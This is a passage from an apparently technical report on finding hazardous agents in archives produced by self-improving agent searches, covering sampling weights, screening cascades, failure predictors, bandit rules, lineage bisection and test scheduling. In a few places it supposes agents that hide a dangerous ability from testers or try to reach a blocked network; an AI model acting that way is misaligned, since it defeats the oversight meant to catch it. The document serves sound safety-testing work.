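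For a pass-or-fail result with a low hazard rate p, S is close to √p, which is 0.1 in the high-risk group and 0.01 in the other. The rule assigns about 131 tests to the 500 high-risk agents and 119 to the rest. A high-risk agent is 100 times as likely to be hazardous but only ten times as likely to be tested (26% against 2.6%). With this split, testing would find 1.3 hazardous agents on average, about half as many as if all the tests went to the high-risk group.

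Overconfident risk estimates can make this allocation worse than one that ignores risk. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide where human labels would be most useful. The mean squared error fell by up to 49.5% for 13 of 19 systems, but rose by 71.7% for one. In one group, scores close to 1 implied that outcomes hardly varied, so the rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to five. A screen that rated thousands of agents as almost certainly safe would cut their share of tests in the same way.

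### Weighting the hazardous agents found

A tester who samples risky agents more heavily can't simply scale up the share of tests that find a hazard. The standard correction, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, counts each hazardous agent found as 1/π agents:

estimated number of hazardous agents = Σ 1/π, summed over the hits.

With the 131 and 119 tests above, each hit in the high-risk group represents 500/131 = 3.8 agents, and each hit in the other group represents 4,500/119 = 37.8. Two hits in the first group and one in the second give an estimate of about 45 agents. Treating the 250 tests as an ordinary random sample would give 60.

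The estimate is right on average because a hazardous agent with chance π of being selected adds 1/π to the total when it is selected and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. The tester must know π for every hazardous agent found, and π must be above zero for every hazardous agent in the population. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies the same correction to test questions, which it groups by how uncertain a substitute model is about them.

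An estimate that is right on average can still mislead when some agents have a tiny chance of being tested. Suppose an archive contains 40 hazardous agents of a familiar kind, each with a 50% chance of a test, and ten of an unfamiliar kind, each with a 0.1% chance. About 99% of samples include none of the ten, so they provide no evidence of the unfamiliar kind and their estimates average 40. In nearly all the others, a single unfamiliar agent adds 1,000 to the estimate, because each agent is weighted by the inverse of its chance of a test. These rare overestimates bring the average over all samples to the correct 50.

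The same problem affects importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often than they occur naturally and weights each one by its natural probability divided by its sampling probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the sampling rule gives some rare outcomes too little probability, their weights can become so large that the estimate collapses. This can happen even when the sample contains more rare outcomes than before, so finding more of them does not necessarily improve the estimate.

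Reserving a share of the tests for ordinary random sampling limits the weights. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that if ordinary sampling makes up a share 1/B of the mixture, no weight can exceed B. In the running example, drawing 50 of the tests from the whole archive gives every agent at least a 1% chance of being tested, so no hit can count as more than 100 agents.

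### Screening every agent before the full tests

A $20 screen on all 5,000 agents costs $100,000 and leaves $400,000, enough for 200 full tests. Suppose the screen flags 150 agents. The tester gives all of these a full test and spends the other 50 on a random draw from the remaining 4,850. If the screen flags 80% of hazardous agents, a single hazardous agent reaches a full test with probability

0.8 + 0.2 × 50/4,850 ≈ 80%.

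Random sampling with 250 tests gives the agent a 5% chance. The two-stage plan gives it only a 1% chance if the screen never flags that kind of agent. The table also shows a plan that moves 50 tests from the flagged agents to the random part.

| Plan | Chance of a full test if the screen flags 80% of such agents | Chance if the screen never flags such agents | Most hazardous agents possible if the random part finds none (95% confidence) |
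|---|---|---|---|
| 250 random tests, no screen | 5% | 5% | 58 in the whole archive |
| 150 flagged, 50 random | 80% | 1% | 280 among the unflagged |
| 100 of the 150 flagged, 100 random | 54% | 2% | 141 among the unflagged |

These are the chances of reaching a full test. If the full test has a sensitivity of 0.8, the second plan's 80% chance of reaching it gives a 64% chance of detection.

Even an inaccurate screen can be worth its cost. If it flagged agents at random, a hazardous agent's chance of a full test would fall only from 5% to 4%, because screening would use up the money for 50 tests. The two-stage plan does better than random sampling if the screen flags more than about 4% of hazardous agents and does not flag too many others. If it flagged 500 agents, the tester could fully test only 150 of them, and a hazardous agent's chance of a full test would fall from 80% to 24%.

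A sensitivity of 80% may be hard to achieve for $20. That amount buys about 11 attempts at the average cost Kapoor and colleagues measured on agent benchmarks, but only two at the average cost of AISI and Irregular's long cyber runs. A screen of short tasks would tend to miss agents that succeed only after using millions of tokens, including some of the most capable ones.

#### What the random part reveals about the screen

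Every flagged agent got a full test, so each hit among them counts as one agent. Only 50 of the 4,850 unflagged agents were tested, chosen at random, so each hit among them counts as 4,850/50 = 97 agents. A single hit in the random sample therefore gives an estimate of about 97 hazardous agents among the unflagged, but the 95% interval runs from 3 to about 510.

Even an interval this wide can show that the screen is poor. Suppose the full tests find four hazardous agents among the 150 flagged and one among the 50 drawn at random from the unflagged. The estimated total is 4 + 97 = 101, so the screen would have flagged only 4% of the hazardous agents. At the favourable end of the interval, it flagged four out of seven, or 57%, still well short of the assumed 80%. If the screen had flagged 80%, about one hazardous agent would remain among the unflagged, and the random draw would have had only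 a 1% chance of including it.

If neither part finds a hazardous agent, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much the tester trusts the screen. Suppose the screen flags 80% of hazardous agents and its misses are independent. It would then miss both of two hazardous agents only 4% of the time, so the tester could say with 95% confidence that the archive contains at most one. Without those assumptions, only the 50 random tests support a limit, which is 280 hazardous agents. The misses may be far from independent, because the screen could miss every agent capable of a new kind of attack.

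Li, Hays and colleagues require this kind of random check in their method, where a cheap automatic labeller marks sessions of coding agents as failures or successes. Every true failure must have some chance of a full check, since the labeller might otherwise miss a whole class of failures without anyone noticing. In their experiment, testing stopped once they could say with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure. When every session was fully checked, testing took 3,045 sessions on average. The labeller and random checks cut the number of full checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Ignoring the cost of the labeller, this saves money only if a full check costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session. A second method, which relied on the labeller only where it seemed confident enough, needed 3,297 full checks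 and 6,291 sessions, more of both than testing without the labeller.

### Staged scoring in agent searches

Searches for good agents already run smaller tests before larger ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used ten SWE-bench tasks to check whether agents could edit code, then gave 50 more tasks to those that passed. They expanded the test to a total of 200 tasks only for agents that solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

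In the Polyglot version of the experiment, an agent had to solve more than 40% of its ten first-stage tasks, meaning at least five, before it received the other 50. An agent that solves half of such tasks on average would fall short 38% of the time.

Poudel and colleagues used a similar cascade for their memory-management programs. The system checked that a program would load, scored it on a small set of tasks, and gave a larger set only to programs that scored well enough. Only programs that passed the last stage entered the archive. One program received a falsely high score after an edit removed the line that limited how much of the memory it kept. The evaluator did not check for this, so Poudel and colleagues added rules that reject such output before scoring. A danger screen would need similar checks, since an agent can get a meaningless result by breaking the test or by failing it.

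Cascades like these can discard the evidence needed to find hazardous agents. An agent that fails the coding check may still be able to run commands and use the network, but if the system deletes it, nobody can test it later. Among the surviving agents, only those that scored well on ordinary work have detailed results, and those results may reveal little about dangerous abilities. Losses also accumulate across stages. If each of three stages keeps 80% of the hazardous agents that reach it, only 51% remain at the end. Testers cannot estimate how many were lost unless some of the rejected agents had a chance of a full test.

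A tester can avoid most of this by storing the code and logs of rejected agents and fully testing a small random sample of them. If the early stages reject 4,000 agents and the tester randomly picks 40, each rejected agent has a 1% chance of being tested, so each dangerous agent found counts as 100. The tester can also add a few danger-related tasks to the first stage, but should withhold the results from the search, which might otherwise select for the dangerous ability or for agents that hide it.

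### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

A tester who has already collected many results can train a model to predict new ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the situations in which a trained agent would fail. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a given starting pose. In the other, a simulated car had to follow a track without hitting a wall. Each test, or episode, used one starting pose or one track.

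The trained agents failed too rarely for a predictor to learn from their failures alone. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and it had been trained for fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the training logs, leaving out the very beginning, when the agents failed all the time. The predictor estimated the probability of failure, f, from the starting situation and how far training had progressed. The humanoid predictor also gave higher probabilities to poses unlike any in the logs.

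The search drew 10,000 starting poses at random (1,000 tracks in the driving task), ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the agent failed. Across five agents, it took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid task, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For driving, it took 5, compared with 1,000. In the median humanoid case, the search took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. Replaying the situations that had caused failures in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid task, and it found none for one agent.

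Estimating the overall failure rate needs a different sampling rule. If situation x occurs naturally with probability p(x) and the tester draws it with probability q(x), each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The variance of the estimate then depends on

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x),

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). A situation that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should therefore appear only ten times as often in the tests, the same ratio as in the stratified example. Uesato and colleagues implemented this by drawing situations at random and accepting each with probability √f.

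The gain was much smaller than in the search for a single failure. To estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 (34 times fewer) and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000 (about 15 times fewer). The predictor can find a single failure by recognising only one kind of failure, but estimating the rate requires tests of every kind that matters.

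#### From situations to agents

Uesato and colleagues came closest to the archive problem when they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing on situations that the predictor rated as difficult led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the latest version was not a safe choice either. However, the predictor was used only to choose test situations, and every version was still tested.

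To choose agents instead, f would have to be the probability that an agent is hazardous, given features such as its tools, its task logs and its screen result. The best chance of a test for estimating the total is then

π = n√f / Σ√f,

where n is the number of full tests and the sum runs over the whole archive. (If the formula gives an agent more than 1, the tester examines it for certain and shares the remaining tests among the others.) The features must be cheap to collect for every agent, and they must still predict danger in agents that differ from the ones the model learned from.

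Finding enough hazardous agents to learn from is harder. Earlier versions of the humanoid fell more often, so they supplied many examples of failure. Earlier and weaker AI agents are usually less likely to complete a dangerous task, so they supply fewer positive examples. A tester would have to get these by other means, such as easier versions of the task, partial progress towards the threshold, or agents running on a stronger language model. A predictor trained on these examples would be useful only if agents that do well on the easier task are also more likely to complete the full one.

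Uesato and colleagues state the corresponding assumption that the final agent's failures bear some resemblance to those of the earlier agents. Their method is insufficient if this is false. They suggest running random tests in parallel as a safeguard, which requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

### When new failures differ from old ones

Later studies have checked how well old failures predict new ones. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran situations from training logs with the final agent in three simulated tasks. The result changed in 2.0% of cases for parking, 7.9% for a humanoid and 10.0% for driving. On the humanoid task, 439 old failures became passes and 406 old passes became failures. In driving, new failures outnumbered new passes. Some changes were probably due to chance.

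A search that starts from old failures may mostly find them again. In driving, one method repeatedly altered recorded failures to raise their predicted chance of failing. In 50 test runs it found 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 were exact copies of recorded ones. Ranking 3,000 freshly drawn situations with the same predictor found 12.2 new failures. A tester searching an archive of agents could make the same mistake by using most of the tests on close relatives of known hazardous agents.

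Predictors also get worse on unfamiliar cases. Xu and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranked a failing situation above a passing one, where guessing would score 50%. A simple neural network trained on situations and their results scored 65% on parking situations like those in its training data. It scored only 43%, worse than guessing, when the car had to reach parking spaces absent from that data.

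*DreamTest* uses a more elaborate predictor, which learns how the agent and its surroundings change from step to step and then simulates a whole episode. Its score fell too, from 83% to 63%, but stayed above chance. With 50 test runs, its best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 on the humanoid task and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best competing predictors. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid task. In parking and driving, much of the advantage came from simulating the episode instead of judging the situation from its description. For an archive, this suggests that danger may be easier to predict from records of what agents do than from their code alone.

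*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar mismatch, between the agent under test and a stand-in agent that supplied the training data. Its method draws a fixed share of tests from the ordinary distribution and the rest from situations with a high predicted failure rate, and corrects the predictor as results arrive. The fixed share means the method can find any failing situation, given enough tests. But if a fifth of the 250 tests in the running example are random, an agent that the predictor wrongly rates as safe has only a 1% chance of being tested.

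More logs from an old agent may not help evaluate a new one, because the new agent may often enter states that the old one never reached. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) presents a method for estimating a new agent's average performance from a different agent's logs, supplemented by trials designed to reach states that are common for the new agent but rare in the existing data. In a small grid world, the mean squared error was 8.8 with 100 logged runs alone, 8.5 after five extra trials with random actions, and 0.09 after five targeted ones. Simply running the new agent five times gave 0.74. The method's advantage over running the new agent shrank with more trials, and it disappeared in one of seven driving comparisons, where there were 500 logged runs and 100 new trials.

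Li, Bi and Ding estimated average performance rather than searching for rare hazards, but test results from an archive can have the same kind of gap. Suppose the tester examined 100 agents from the early generations and none had a tool for scanning networks, but 300 agents in the current archive have one. The 100 results contain no evidence about what the tool makes possible, so a predictor trained on them may rate all 300 agents as safe. The tester could put these agents in a separate group and use 30 of the full tests on members chosen at random, which would give each a 10% chance of being tested, whatever its predicted risk.

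## Letting earlier results decide which agent to test next

Risk weights fixed in advance do not change in response to test results. If the first 50 full tests reveal two hazardous agents with the same parent, a tester using fixed weights still runs the other 200 as planned. An adaptive rule uses each result to choose the next test. Researchers have tried such rules on archives of coding agents, but to find agents that program well, so this section's figures for dangerous agents come from calculations, not experiments.

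### Thompson sampling

The standard model for using earlier results to choose the next agent is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each machine represents an agent, and each play represents a run on a dangerous task, which ends in success or failure.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, represents what the tester knows about each agent's success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over rates from 0 to 1. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011), an untested agent starts with Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as the numbers grow. In each round, the tester draws a random rate from every agent's curve, runs the agent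 with the highest draw, and updates that agent's curve.

Suppose agent A has succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and B in 2 of 10, while C is untested. The table shows two rounds with invented draws.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Beta(7, 5), mean 0.58 | Beta(3, 9), mean 0.25 | Beta(1, 1), mean 0.50 |
| Round 1 draws | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 run | | | fails |
| Updated curves | Beta(7, 5), mean 0.58 | Beta(3, 9), mean 0.25 | Beta(1, 2), mean 0.33 |
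| Round 2 draws | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Round 2 run | succeeds | | |
| Updated curves | Beta(8, 5), mean 0.62 | Beta(3, 9), mean 0.25 | Beta(1, 2), mean 0.33 |

At the start, A has a 57% chance of the highest draw, C 41% and B 2%. C's chance is high because nobody has run it yet, so its rate could be anything. After the two rounds, the chances are 82% for A, 16% for C and 2% for B.

### Making new agents or scoring old ones

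A search with a fixed budget can use it to create new agents or to test existing ones further. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores each new agent immediately, so a weak one can use up task runs that would have been more informative on an older agent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, separated the decision to create an agent from the decision to test one, and made these decisions one task run at a time.

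Their system creates a new agent whenever

N^0.6 ≥ the number of agents in the archive,

where N is the number of task runs so far. Otherwise it runs an existing agent on one more task. Under this rule, 200 task runs support an archive of about 24 agents and 800 support about 55.

Thompson sampling then picks the agent. The system uses each agent's own successes and failures to choose which agent to score, and adds those of all its descendants to choose a parent. Suppose an agent solved 3 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solved 24 of their 40. The curve for scoring it is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33, but the curve for choosing it as a parent is Beta(28, 24), with a mean of 0.54. The system also multiplies both numbers in each curve by the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the draws vary widely at first and favour the leaders more consistently towards the end.

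Descendants' results predicted a lineage's future better than an agent's own score did. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the pooled estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best score among an agent's descendants, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular. The Darwin Gödel Machine's estimate correlated at 0.29. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.38.

After 800 task runs, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computer time, using 517 CPU-hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. Running many steps in parallel contributed to this advantage. Both systems made the same number of task runs, so the results do not show that a tester could manage with fewer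 tests.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept these selection rules but changed how an agent gets modified. Instead of a single failure, the editing model receives an agent's records on two tasks, or the records of two agents from different lineages on the same task. With 200 task runs and 24 new agents, the best agent improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on SWE-bench, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot it improved from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The gain comes mainly from better edits rather than a better division of the budget. Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few repeat searches.

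The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws tasks at random, and Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) found in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that agents could get high scores simply because they had drawn easy tasks. This weakness matters more for danger tests than for coding scores, but a tester can avoid it by giving every agent the same tasks. Pooling a lineage's results can also hide a dangerous agent. If one agent in a lineage of 100 always completes a dangerous task and the others never do, testing them all equally gives the lineage a success rate of only 1%.

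### The question determines the next test

Bandit rules have different purposes, and a rule that is good for one purpose can be wasteful for another. If an agent counts as hazardous when it would succeed in more than 20% of runs, the curves after the second round give a probability of being hazardous of over 99.9% for A, 62% for B and 64% for C.

A tester looking for the best performer would mostly keep running A, since it has the highest draw 82% of the time. Even for this purpose, ordinary Thompson sampling can give too many runs to the leader and too few to its rivals. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) describes a remedy called top-two Thompson sampling. The tester runs the agent with the highest draw only part of the time. Otherwise, the tester repeats the draws until a different agent has the highest one, then runs that agent.

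If the tester only needs to know whether any of the three is hazardous, A's results are enough and testing can stop. A tester who needs a list of hazardous agents should report A and move on to B and C. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) study this second version in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*. Their tester reports each option as soon as it is clearly above a threshold, without first proving that the others are below it. They show that an efficient rule for this task differs considerably from one for finding the best option.

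If the goal is instead to estimate prevalence, more runs of A would add almost nothing, so among these three agents the useful runs are on B and C. In an archive of 5,000 agents, testing a fourth agent chosen at random would usually improve the estimate more than another run on any of the three.

The number of runs can differ even more than the choice of agent. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, worked out the fewest runs, on average, that could establish whether any option lies beyond a threshold. They wrote about the lowest rate, but the same mathematics covers the highest. If some option is beyond the threshold, the ideal plan runs only the most extreme one. If none is, the plan has to run them all, in proportion to

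1 / d(μ, γ),

where μ is an option's true rate, γ is the threshold and d measures how easily a run can tell the two apart (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

With a threshold of 20% and 95% confidence, testing an agent whose true rate is 60% could show in about 7 runs that at least one agent is above the threshold. If the three agents' true rates were 15%, 10% and 1%, showing that all of them are below the threshold would take at least 400 runs on average, with 78% of them on the first agent, 18% on the second and 4% on the third. Thompson sampling suits the first case but not the second, because it keeps concentrating runs on the agent that appears to have the highest rate.

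Kaufmann and colleagues' own rule, Murphy sampling, handles both. The tester repeats the draws until at least one agent's drawn rate is above the threshold, then runs the agent with the highest drawn rate. Because the tester always assumes that some agent is above the threshold, it keeps returning to whichever agent could still turn out to be. The proof that this rule is optimal concerns a fixed set of options with many runs of each, which is very different from 250 tests spread over 5,000 agents.

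### When there is nothing to learn from yet

All these rules rely on differences between agents' results. If only one agent in 5,000 is hazardous and the test reports only pass or fail, every result before the first hit is the same. The tester can rule out the agents already tested, as with random sampling, but learns nothing about which agent to test next. In the running example, 95% of searches would use all 250 tests without a hit.

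The usual starting curve makes matters worse, because Beta(1, 1) gives an untested agent an average success rate of 50%. Suppose one agent has succeeded in its only run and the other 4,999 are untested. With so many draws from untested agents, some will be very close to 1. The successful agent has the highest draw only 0.04% of the time, so Thompson sampling would almost certainly test a different agent next. A starting curve concentrated near zero avoids this, but the tester has to choose it before seeing any hazardous agents.

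Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, prove a lower bound on the average number of runs needed to find one rare option in an endless supply. Each option is independently rare with probability π, and the result of each run follows one of two known distributions, one for ordinary options and one for rare ones. As π becomes small, any reliable search needs at least about 1/π runs on average, and more if single runs do not separate the two kinds well.

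They also describe a simple search that comes close to this limit. Suppose each run flags a hazardous agent 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. The tester keeps a count for the current agent, adding 1 for a flag and subtracting 1 otherwise. If the count falls below zero, the tester moves to the next agent, and if it reaches a high enough level, the search ends. The tester spends an average of 1.7 runs on a harmless agent before moving on, while a hazardous agent's count has a 75% chance of never falling below zero. The whole search then takes about 2.2/π runs on average, or 11,100 when one agent in 5,000 is hazardous.

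Testing every agent the same fixed number of times would take at least 56,000 runs in total for an error rate of 5%. Adapting to the results therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of five, but even with perfect runs the average could not fall below 5,000. At $100 per run, the adaptive search would cost $1.1 million, more than twice the budget in the running example. Most of that money would be spent on finding a hazardous agent, since confirming one takes only a few extra runs.

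#### Dropping the weakest candidates in rounds

An adaptive rule can start learning before the first hit if the test gives graded scores. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) analyses a method that measures every option crudely, drops those with negative readings, and measures the rest again. Each round drops about half of the ordinary options, so later rounds can measure each remaining option more precisely while spending less of the budget.

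The theorem for distilled sensing assumes that ordinary options have a true signal of zero, that rare ones share the same positive signal, and that the noise follows a bell curve. Out of p options, p^(1−β) are rare, with β between 0 and 1. A tester who measures every option once with equal precision can find the rare ones reliably only if the signal grows in proportion to √(log p). With distilled sensing, the tester can find nearly all of them with few false alarms even if the signal grows arbitrarily slowly with p, and can tell whether any exist if the signal is a large enough constant.

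The theorem's conditions exclude the hardest case, a single hazardous agent in an archive of any size. For 5,000 agents and β = 0.5, the formula gives about 71 rare agents, and that number grows with the archive. The rare agents must also stand out slightly from the first crude measurement on, and agents that need very long runs would not. The related strict-budget method in *Quick Search for Rare Events* (Tajer and Poor, 2012) never returns to options it has dropped, so the plan limits the number of rounds.

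### Tracing a hazard through its lineage

Agents inherit code, and Liu and colleagues warn that a harmful self-edit can persist in later descendants. After the first confirmed hit, the parent is usually the best agent to test next, because its result helps predict the results of the others. If the parent is hazardous too, the hit's siblings probably inherited the same ability, and the search should continue among earlier ancestors. If the parent is clean, the edit that produced the hit is the likely cause, and the hit's own descendants are more important to test than its siblings.

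When the line of ancestors is long, the tester can find the origin by bisection, as programmers do when they look for the change that introduced a bug. Suppose the hit is the last of 64 agents in a line, and a hazard persists once it arises. The tester examines agent 32. If it is hazardous, the origin is among the first 32 agents, and if not, it is among the last 32. Each test halves the possibilities, so six tests find the origin because 2^6 = 64. They cost $12,000 at $2,000 each, compared with $126,000 for testing the other 63 agents. (If each generation in the running example descends from earlier ones, no line is longer than 25 agents, and five tests are enough.)

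Finding the first hazardous agent also identifies every branch that may have inherited the hazard. If that agent has 300 descendants, the operator can stop using all of them as parents while the tester checks a sample.

The method can fail when a lineage loses a hazardous ability and later regains it. *Beneath the Surface* found that agents can lose abilities their ancestors had, and a later edit could restore one. Suppose agents 10 to 20 are hazardous, 21 to 40 are not, and 41 to 64 are again. The tester examines agents 32, 48, 40, 44, 42 and 41 and concludes that the hazard began with agent 41. The hazard did return there, but it first arose with agent 10, so the tests have missed 11 hazardous agents and any side branches that kept the ability. Testing a few early ancestors at random, or agents on other branches, gives some chance of finding the earlier hazard.

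Test errors also mislead the search, because a tester who misses a hazardous agent then looks only at later agents and places the origin too late. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and no false alarms, the six tests identify the right agent only 53% of the time, averaged over the 64 possible origins. If the tester repeats every clean test once and treats an agent as clean only when both results are clean, this rises to 89%, assuming the errors are independent, but the search needs about ten tests instead of six. Testing the parent of the supposed origin especially thoroughly is also worthwhile, since misses always make the supposed origin later than the true one.

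### What relatives reveal about untested agents

An operator may also estimate an untested agent's score from the results of its relatives. Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation, a technique from evolutionary computing, fills in a missing test result from a close relative that was tested. Fu and colleagues use a simpler method in a search for coding agents, giving each new agent its parent's score until its own is ready.

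A language model can provide a second source of evidence by comparing the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6 for a 50-task coding test. In one search, this approach reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 new agents, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80. Three repeats gave results between 32.0% and 35.6%. The comparisons are a cheap way to choose which agent to test next, but a model that can judge which code will solve more exercises may not recognise a dangerous ability.

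Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, measured how much the parent agent and the edit made to it each help predict the child's score. They point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives every untested agent the same starting curve, whatever its code contains. Their alternative predicts a child's score from the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. They fitted it to 96 edits with known results. It ranked edits left out of the fitting only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34.

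Even so, the predictions had some value. In twelve searches with GPT-4o on a set of short programming tasks, the final agents solved 87.0% on average, compared with 84.2% when the predictor used only the parent's score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule gave 85.1%, close enough to 87.0% that chance could explain the difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two rules gave 86.6% and 86.5%.

Finding a dangerous ability in one agent is a good reason to test its untested relatives sooner. A clean result for an agent's parent is only a weak reason to test that agent later, because every new dangerous ability first appears in an agent whose parent lacked it. A tester who assumed that agents with clean parents were also clean would miss these first cases.

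### Estimating prevalence after follow-up tests

Follow-up tests find more hazardous agents, but they also distort a simple estimate of prevalence. Suppose 250 random tests find one hazardous agent. The tester then examines its relatives, the relatives of any that prove hazardous, and so on, and finds 10 more hazardous agents in 20 tests. All 270 tests together give 11 hazardous agents, or 4.1%, which would mean about 204 in the archive. That estimate is too high because the tester chose the last 20 agents for their relation to agents already found hazardous. The random tests alone give one in 250, or 20 in the archive.

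The simplest remedy is to leave the follow-up tests out of the estimate. Adaptive cluster sampling, which the statistician Steven Thompson (not the Thompson of Thompson sampling) introduced in 1990, uses them. The tester decides in advance which agents count as neighbours, such as an agent's parent and children, then draws a random sample of agents to test. Whenever an agent is hazardous, the tester tests all its neighbours, and continues until no hazardous agent has an untested neighbour. Hazardous agents connected in this way form a network, and drawing any one of them in the first sample leads the tester to all the others.

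A network of m hazardous agents is therefore more likely to turn up than a single agent. Its chance of turning up, π, comes from the detection formula for random sampling, with K = m. The estimate counts each network once and divides its size by this chance:

estimated number of hazardous agents = Σ m/π, summed over the networks found.

For the 11 agents in the example, π is 43%, so the estimate is 11/0.43, or about 25 agents. If these are the only hazardous agents in the archive, the tester finds all 11 in 43% of samples and none in the rest, so the estimates average 11, the true number.

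Follow-up reduces the standard deviation of the estimate only modestly, from 14.4 agents with only the random tests to 12.6, and adds $40,000 to the cost. The better estimate alone would hardly be worth that, but a tester who needs to find the relatives anyway can use the results to improve the estimate at no extra cost.

The correction also depends on finishing the follow-up. If the money runs out while some neighbours are untested, the size of the network is unknown, and so is the probability that the sample would include it. A missed hazardous agent can split one network into two or hide part of it. Large families are especially expensive to follow up, because a hazardous agent with 40 children requires 40 tests even if none of them inherited the hazard. In the running example, those tests would cost $80,000, about a sixth of the budget, so a tester who plans to use this method needs to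 set money aside for follow-up before drawing the first sample.

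## Scheduling tests by generation, compute or calendar time

The tester also has to decide when to run each round of tests. In the running example, $500,000 pays for 250 full tests, which could be run ten a week, 50 every five weeks or all at the end. The timing affects the detection delay, the time between when a hazardous agent appears and the first test that finds one. A schedule also needs a trigger, the condition that starts a round.

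No published study seems to have measured detection delay on an archive of agents, so the delays given here are calculated. The company rules concern single models, and applying them to an archive requires interpretation.

### Four triggers

A generation trigger starts a round of testing after a set number of generations, so testing speeds up when the search does. It doesn't keep coverage steady when generations change in size. If the search goes from 200 new agents per generation to 1,000, ten tests per generation cover 1% of the new agents instead of 5%. Counting new agents instead of generations avoids this, and also works for searches such as the Darwin Gödel Machine that add agents one at a time. But neither count rises when an operator replaces the language model that all 5,000 agents use, although this could change what they can all do.

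A compute trigger starts a round of tests after the search has used a set amount of computation or money. Suppose the tester runs ten tests for every $55,000 of search spending, which pays for 200 agents at the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of $275. If a cheaper model cuts the cost per agent to $27.50, the search adds 2,000 agents between rounds, and ten tests cover 0.5% of them instead of 5%. A trigger based on training compute would never start a round in a search like this one, which rewrites scaffolds and leaves the language model unchanged.

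A calendar trigger is the easiest to plan for and audit, but the amount of change in a week or a month varies. If the search doubles its speed, a weekly round skips twice as many generations, and ten tests cover 2.5% of the newcomers. Developers of single models face a similar problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

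An event trigger starts a round of tests when something unusual happens, such as a jump in an agent's score or an attempt to reach a blocked network. It can react within hours, but only if the danger comes with such an event. A score trigger would miss an edit that lets an agent exploit a software flaw without raising its score on ordinary coding tasks. A trigger set at a gain of 10 points over the parent would also miss a lineage that gains 3 points in each of ten generations, or 30 points in total. Comparing each agent with its last fully tested ancestor would catch the gradual rise, but not the edit that leaves the score unchanged.

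These weaknesses differ, so it makes sense to combine triggers. The tester could run a round after every 200 new agents or every two weeks, whichever comes first, and keep some tests in reserve for events. The reserve comes out of the same budget, so if the tester keeps 50 tests for events, the other 200 allow eight a week.

### Mean detection delay

Suppose rounds are T weeks apart, and each has a probability d of finding the hazard, independently of the others. The hazard appears at a random moment between two rounds, so the next round is T/2 weeks away on average. It takes 1/d rounds on average to detect the hazard, which means 1/d − 1 further intervals after the first round. The mean delay is therefore

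T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With a round every four weeks, the mean delay is 3 weeks if d is 80% and 18 weeks if d is 20%.

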